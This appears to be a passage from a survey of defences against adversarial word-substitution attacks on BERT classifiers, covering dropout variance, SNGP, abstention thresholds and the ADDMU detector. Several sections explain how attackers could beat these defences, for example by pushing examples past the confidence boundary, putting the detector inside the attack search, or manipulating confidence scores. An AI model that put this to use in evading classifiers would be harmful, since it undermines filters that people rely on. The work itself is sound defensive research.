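Limiting the influence of single tokens should help most when an attacker changes only one. On a 43-word news story, dynamic attention masks four to eight tokens per layer, which could cover a single altered word but not all of the nine or so that TextFooler typically changes. None of the four studies reports ASR1, so this is a guess.

The limited evidence is mixed. Liong and colleagues show one SST-2 review in which changing "solid" to "hard" fooled an ordinary BERT but not one trained with S-Attend. Hou and colleagues put their attention mechanism into T5, a text-generating model, and attacked the wording of its instructions. The mechanism's advantage grew with the number of altered words, which may be because T5 had lost little accuracy when only a few words had changed.

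SP-Attack would be a good test. Testing the random defences would require submitting each candidate several times and taking the majority label.

### Confidence on the remaining errors

Only Shen and colleagues come close to measuring confidence on errors. They changed the attacks to continue until the wrong class had a probability above 60%. A defence that kept the model's confidence in its wrong answers at 55% would therefore score as well as one that prevented those errors, and the study's attack success rates can't be compared directly with those from other studies.

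Shen and colleagues also grouped adversarial examples by the unprotected classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Dynamic attention still got 13% of the examples wrong in the group below 65% confidence, and 43% in the group above 95%. For dropout, the figures were 31% and 68%. The percentages for all eight groups fit a total of 500 examples, of which 183 had fooled the unprotected classifier with more than 95% confidence. Of the 149 that still fooled dynamic attention, 78 came from that group, so the group made up 37% of all the examples but 52% of the remaining errors. Dynamic attention mostly corrects errors that the unprotected classifier made with less confidence. The paper doesn't report how confident the protected classifier was in the errors it still made.

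Averaging several random runs could lower that confidence. With dropout, the probability varied across 100 runs with a mean standard deviation of 0.37 on adversarial texts, compared with 0.03 on unaltered ones. A probability with a standard deviation of 0.37 can't average more than about 83%, so the averaged classifier would be noticeably less confident on such texts. A large spread could also serve as a warning, which is the idea behind using dropout to estimate uncertainty. With dynamic attention, the standard deviations were closer, at 0.10 on adversarial texts and 0.03 on unaltered ones. This consistency makes its errors harder to spot, although it also helps against repeated submissions.

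## Output layers that signal doubt, and abstention

A classifier can abstain, or decline to answer, when a prediction looks doubtful, but it needs a score that separates doubtful predictions from sound ones. Ordinary confidence is one candidate, but it depends only on the logits, and an attacker who keeps changing words can widen the gap between them in favour of a wrong class. Researchers have therefore looked for other scores by repeating the prediction with dropout left on, making the output layer respond to a text's distance from the training data, and training networks on meaningless text. Most of their tests used unfamiliar or meaningless text, which poses a different problem from text an attacker has searched for.

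### Repeated predictions with dropout left on

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal values, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when making predictions and runs the same text through the network several times, without changing any weights. The probabilities vary between runs, and a large spread suggests that the prediction is fragile.

Two invented reviews show what the spread can add to the average.

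| Probability of "favourable" in five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.133 |

Mean confidence is 80% for both reviews, but the second prediction collapsed in one of the runs.

Averaging the dropout runs helps on unfamiliar text. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to sort requests to a virtual assistant into 150 services, then added requests that belonged to none of them. An ordinary BERT gave a random in-scope request more confidence than a random out-of-scope one 89.7% of the time. Averaging ten dropout runs raised this to 93.8%.

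On attacked text, the variance over several runs doesn't reliably detect adversarial examples better than ordinary confidence from a single run. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the variance over ten runs, with a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary texts. On AG News, the variance caught 82.0% of TextFooler's examples, while ordinary confidence caught 95.2%. On SNLI, the variance caught 65.1% and ordinary confidence caught 56.7%.

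### An output layer that responds to distance

The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) changes the network itself. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it, and Liu and colleagues' 2022 study describes it more fully. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs and becomes less certain as the distance from them grows. An ordinary output layer's confidence depends instead on which side of the decision boundary a text lies and how far from it, so a text unlike anything in the training data can still get 99% confidence.

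SNGP replaces BERT's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process:

1. Multiply the summary vector $h$ by a fixed random matrix, add fixed random offsets and take the cosine of each result. This gives a list of features, $\phi$.
2. Compute each logit as a weighted sum of the features. Training adjusts these weights in the usual way.
3. Compute a variance, $v = \phi^T \Sigma \phi$. The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from the features of the training texts, and it makes $v$ small for texts that resemble them.
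4. Divide all the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ before the softmax.

The random features in the first step measure how close the summary vectors of two texts are. The dot product of the two texts' features is approximately $e^{-d^2/2}$, up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the distance between the vectors. The exponential is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

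The fourth step gives every text its own temperature. A text with a logit gap of 4 and a variance of 1 gets a temperature of 1.18 and a confidence of 96.7%. With the same gap and a variance of 20, the temperature is 2.98 and the confidence is 79.3%. Unlike a single fitted temperature, per-text temperatures can change how texts rank by confidence in a two-class task. They could therefore lower confidence on errors relative to correct predictions if the errors lie further from the training data.

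The other change, spectral normalization, is meant to make distances between summary vectors reflect distances between texts. It shrinks any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a chosen limit. If a block's output magnifies differences in its input by at most a factor $\alpha$, where $\alpha < 1$, then adding the input to the output multiplies the distance between two texts by between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, two texts that start 1 apart are between 0.25 and 2.25 apart after two blocks. The upper limit resembles the bounds that Newhouse and colleagues placed on transformers. The lower limit stops the network from giving very different texts nearly the same vector.

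In BERT, however, Liu and colleagues normalized only the pooler, a single layer that processes the marker's vector before classification. They found that pre-trained BERT already preserved distances well and that constraining its 12 main layers might harm accuracy and calibration. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover those layers.

These are their results on the virtual assistant task. The last column is the share of pairs in which the in-scope request got a higher confidence score than the out-of-scope one.

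| Version of BERT | Accuracy on in-scope requests | ECE | In-scope request ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 0.024 | 89.7% |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 92.2% |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 94.1% |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 96.9% |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 96.1% | 0.021 | 93.8% |
| 10 separately trained networks | 97.5% | 0.013 | 96.4% |

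SNGP ranked requests about as well as ten networks did, using a single run of one network. But Liu and colleagues appear to have trained it for 40 epochs and the ordinary BERT for 150, so some of its advantage over the ordinary BERT may come from shorter training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still counts SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network, but adds that it misses the uncertainty that appears when separately trained networks disagree.

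The BERT experiment did not test word-substitution attacks, and its result may not apply to them. An out-of-scope request belongs to none of the classifier's classes, whereas an adversarial example is nearly identical to a text that the classifier handles well. The attack must still move the summary vector far enough to change the label. If the vector lands between the classes, the variance should rise and confidence should fall, but if it lands among training texts of the wrong class, SNGP will assign the wrong label with high confidence.

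A low attack success rate for SNGP would also need checking, because the variance can mislead the attacker's search. For the text with a gap of 4 and a variance of 1, one word change might lower the gap to 3 and the confidence to 92.7%. Another might leave the gap at 4 but raise the variance to 20, which lowers the confidence to 79.3%. TextFooler would keep the second change, although it brings the label no closer to flipping. A tester could avoid this by using the logits from step 2 to guide the search and computing the final confidence afterwards. The division in step 4 doesn't change the label when all classes share one variance, as they did in this experiment, so it can't remove any adversarial examples.

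### An "invalid" class and training for uncertainty

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) studied texts that have no right label. They made these from ordinary test texts in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically, shuffling them or replacing the least important half with random words. On SST-2, RoBERTa, their main model, had a mean confidence of 99.75% on ordinary reviews and 99.13% on the meaningless ones.

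They compared three ways of recognizing such texts:

- **A threshold.** Leave the network as it is, fit a temperature, and reject any text whose confidence falls below a chosen level.
- **Entropy training and a threshold.** Train for three more epochs with a term that rewards the network for spreading its probabilities evenly over the classes on meaningless texts, then apply a threshold.
- **An extra class.** Add an output for "invalid" and train the network to choose it for meaningless texts.

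The loss for entropy training is

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} - \lambda H_{\text{meaningless}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With two classes, $H$ is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for 99% against 1%, so the loss falls as the network becomes less certain about nonsense. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward certainty if training minimizes the loss.)

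The table gives accuracy on ordinary texts, followed by the share of meaningless texts that each method recognized.

| Dataset | Unmodified accuracy | Threshold | Entropy training and threshold | "Invalid" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 83.4 / 58.0 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 97.1 |
| SNLI | 90.9% | 88.0 / 54.7 | 89.7 / 93.5 | 90.9 / 98.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.7% | 90.3 / 29.2 | 90.3 / 88.7 | 90.1 / 95.2 |
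| MRPC | 89.5% | 89.5 / 36.8 | 88.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 99.8 |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 90.4 / 35.8 | 92.7 / 95.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 |

Ordinary confidence scores detected little of the nonsense, even after temperature scaling. Training on examples of nonsense worked far better, but lowered accuracy by up to about two points. The test sets contained all nine kinds of nonsense, so much of the gain may come from the model having seen those kinds in training. However, Gupta and colleagues found that training on one kind could help with others.

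They also report that better calibration did not improve how models responded to meaningless text. Label smoothing, for example, lowered the ECE on MNLI from 0.11 to 0.06, but predictions on texts with rearranged words still matched the expected label 82% of the time. That test counts labels, so it doesn't measure whether confidence on the meaningless texts fell. Temperature scaling can't change labels, so the small differences that the study reports for it must have another source, such as a fresh random shuffle.

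Gupta and colleagues did not test these methods against word-substitution attacks, and rejecting the input isn't the ideal response to a successful attack. "A quaint and gently comical film" makes sense, so a robust classifier should label it correctly. An "invalid" class might still catch clumsy attacks, such as the 30% of BeamAttack's fact-checking examples that competition judges found nonsensical.

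### What counts as a success when the classifier can abstain

Under the usual definition, an attack succeeds as soon as the label is wrong. If the classifier can abstain, the attack should also have to get past the threshold. For a confidence threshold $\theta$, the success rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}_\theta = \frac{\text{texts wrong after the attack with confidence} \ge \theta}{\text{texts right before the attack with confidence} \ge \theta}$$

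The numerator counts only texts that are also in the denominator. For scores where high values mean doubt, such as dropout variance, the inequalities are reversed.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts correctly, each with more than 95% confidence. After an attack it gets 70 of them wrong.

| Confidence after the attack | Wrong | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 10 | 16 |
| 80% to 95% | 15 | 8 |
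| 65% to 80% | 20 | 4 |
| Below 65% | 25 | 2 |

The effect of a threshold on these texts is as follows.

| Threshold | Errors that get through | Correct answers that get through | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 45 | 28 | 25 | 2 |
| 80% | 25 | 24 | 45 | 6 |
| 95% | 10 | 16 | 60 | 14 |

A threshold of 95% cuts the attack's success rate from 70% to 10%, but it also rejects nearly half of the correct answers, and 10 of the 26 answers that get through are still wrong. The threshold will reject some unaltered texts too. The success rate is meaningful only alongside the share of unaltered texts it rejects, because a classifier that rejected everything would have no confident errors.

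Rejections are also useful to some attackers. A spammer who can't get messages past a filter may be satisfied with sending thousands of them to human reviewers. In the example, the 95% threshold sends 74 of the 100 attacked texts to a person.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The figures in that example depend on when the attack stops. Common attacks stop once the label flips, which tends to leave the altered text just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. With a 75% threshold, the classifier would reject the "comical" version of the earlier film review, at 56% confidence, and accept the "laughable" version, at 79%. An attacker who knew about the threshold would therefore choose "laughable".

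Yin and colleagues tested this on BERT by continuing the attacks until the wrong class's probability reached 90% on three datasets and 70% on SNLI. They chose these levels so that BERT's mean confidence would be about the same on adversarial examples as on ordinary texts. They call the resulting texts far-boundary examples. The longer search hardly affected quality. On SST-2, people rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning at 3.96 out of 5 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones.

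They used these examples to test several detectors. One was ordinary confidence. Another, called RDE, estimates how typical a text's internal vector is of its predicted class. Their own method, ADDMU, combines two scores:

1. Run the text ten times with 20% dropout and compute the variance of the probabilities.
2. Make 100 copies of the text with between 10% and 40% of the tokens masked at random. Run each one without dropout, and average how much probability the originally predicted class loses from 100%. (For SNLI, they used 25 copies with 10% masked.)
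3. For each score, find the share of ordinary training texts that score at least as high.
4. Multiply the two shares. A small product means that the text is suspicious.

For example, if 4% of ordinary texts have at least as high a variance and 10% lose at least as much probability under masking, the product is 0.004. For a text in the middle of both rankings, it is 0.25. The masking score relies on adversarial examples being fragile, since masking a few words may remove the one that caused the error.

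The table shows the share of TextFooler's examples that each detector caught when it also flagged 10% of ordinary texts. The first figure is for ordinary attacks and the second for far-boundary ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary confidence | RDE | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0% → 31.2% | 62.9% → 31.9% | 67.1% → 62.0% |
| AG News | 95.2% → 82.0% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 99.2% → 97.5% |
| Yelp | 73.9% → 66.0% | 72.0% → 31.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% |
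| SNLI | 56.7% → 26.8% | 46.3% → 43.1% | 68.9% → 53.6% |

On SST-2, pushing the adversarial examples farther past the boundary halved the share that ordinary confidence caught, while ADDMU's share fell by only five percentage points. Suppose both versions of the attack fool BERT on 80 of 100 texts. A confidence threshold would let through about 29 ordinary examples and 55 far-boundary ones, while ADDMU would let through about 26 and 30. ADDMU's extra computation therefore improves detection very little on ordinary attacks. On most datasets, it needs 110 runs of BERT per text in addition to the original prediction.

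Yin and colleagues are too harsh in describing the older detectors as worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They assume that guessing would give an F1 score of 50%, where F1 combines the share of examples caught with the share of flags that are correct. Random guessing that flags 10% of ordinary texts would give an F1 of about 17%, while RDE scored 45.0% on SST-2.

The far-boundary attack is also weaker than it could be, because it stops as soon as it reaches its target confidence. Every far-boundary example on AG News had at least 90% confidence, yet a confidence threshold caught 82.0% of them, so the threshold must have been above 90%. An attacker who knew the threshold would aim for it instead.

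In some of the examples that ADDMU missed, the attack had changed the review's actual sentiment, so the classifier's new label was correct. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel altered reviews from SST-2. Among TextFooler's examples, the sentiment had changed in 36% of those that ADDMU missed and 13% of those it caught. For BAE, the figures were 60% and 14%. One BAE example changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen".

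The two scores can also help choose examples for retraining. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on SST-2 was 94.3%. Retraining on 11,199 adversarial examples lowered it to 87.4%. Retraining on only the 2,799 of these with a high dropout variance and a small loss under masking lowered it slightly more, to 85.1%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Confident errors in reading comprehension

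Few studies report how confident BERT is when altered text causes it to make a mistake. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) did so in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, for a task in which the network marks the answer to a question within a paragraph. Without changing the answer itself, they replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, replaced 25% of the characters with lookalikes, or paraphrased whole sentences.

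BERT was less confident in its errors than an older network built on ELMo word vectors. When Wu and colleagues trained the networks on altered text, word changes produced the most high-confidence errors. They conclude that an attacker who wants a confident error should change words.

The comparison between the two networks probably favours BERT. Wu and colleagues measure confidence by how concentrated the probabilities are over all the words in the paragraph, but their BERT software gave only the chosen word's probability. They assumed the rest was spread evenly over the other words, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with that probability. In a 100-word paragraph, a chosen word with a probability of 60% gets a confidence of 0.45 under this assumption. If a single other word had the remaining 40%, the confidence would be 0.85.

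The finding about word changes doesn't depend on comparing networks, but it has other limits. The changes were random, not chosen to do the most damage, and people judged that the paragraph kept its meaning in only 65% of cases. Changing a quarter of a paragraph also alters many words, so the result is weak evidence about single-word attacks.

### One-word attacks against a threshold

A threshold should make one-word attacks harder, since the one change has to move the text some distance past the boundary. Some texts that an attacker could flip by changing one word will now need two changes, so ASR1 should fall by more than ASR. None of these studies counts one-word successes separately.

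BAE's results hint that one-word changes are harder to detect, but they don't establish it. Xu and colleagues found that BAE's successful attacks were more likely than TextFooler's to change only one word. On SST-2, ADDMU caught 45.9% of BAE's examples and 67.1% of TextFooler's, but the gap was much smaller on AG News, where it caught 96.4% and 99.2%. Changes to the sentences' actual sentiment may explain most of the SST-2 result.

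If the classifier returns its confidence, an attacker using SP-Attack could easily adapt to a threshold by picking the most confident error among the one-word changes already found, without any further queries. A defender could use the exhaustive test of one-word variants described earlier to get the exact success rate at every threshold from a single set of runs.

### Attacks on the score itself

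Without changing any labels, an attacker can also damage a system that abstains. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right at 97% confidence and 10 wrong at 80%, so a 90% confidence threshold rejects exactly the errors. An attack then lowers the confidence of the correct predictions to 85% and raises that of the errors to 95%. Accuracy is still 90% and the ordinary attack success rate is zero, but the classifier now answers only the ten texts it gets wrong.

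Recent work on confidence under attack mostly concerns large language models, which can state their confidence in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that effective attacks lowered stated confidence by 20% on average and often changed the answers. Attacks aimed at confidence lowered it more than attacks that ignored it. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses stated confidence to guide a search for word substitutions, which succeeded more often than searches that used only the label. A published doubt score can therefore help an attacker in the same way as the probabilities TextFooler reads.

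*JevAdvBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually evaluate abstention on benign inputs, and it tests a confidence threshold under attack. It uses Jev, a newer family of decision models that synonym substitutions barely affect, so its results can't show how a BERT classifier would perform.

The obvious missing test for BERT is an attack that includes the detector in its search. The attacks in the main ADDMU comparison look for text that gets a wrong label, with high probability in the far-boundary version, but none is designed to lower ADDMU's scores. An attacker with a copy of the system could compute both scores for every candidate text and keep searching until one passed the detector. At 110 extra runs per candidate, a search that normally takes 100 queries would need about 11,000 runs of BERT. That is feasible on a private copy, and the attacker could avoid most of those runs by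 checking only candidates that already flip the label.
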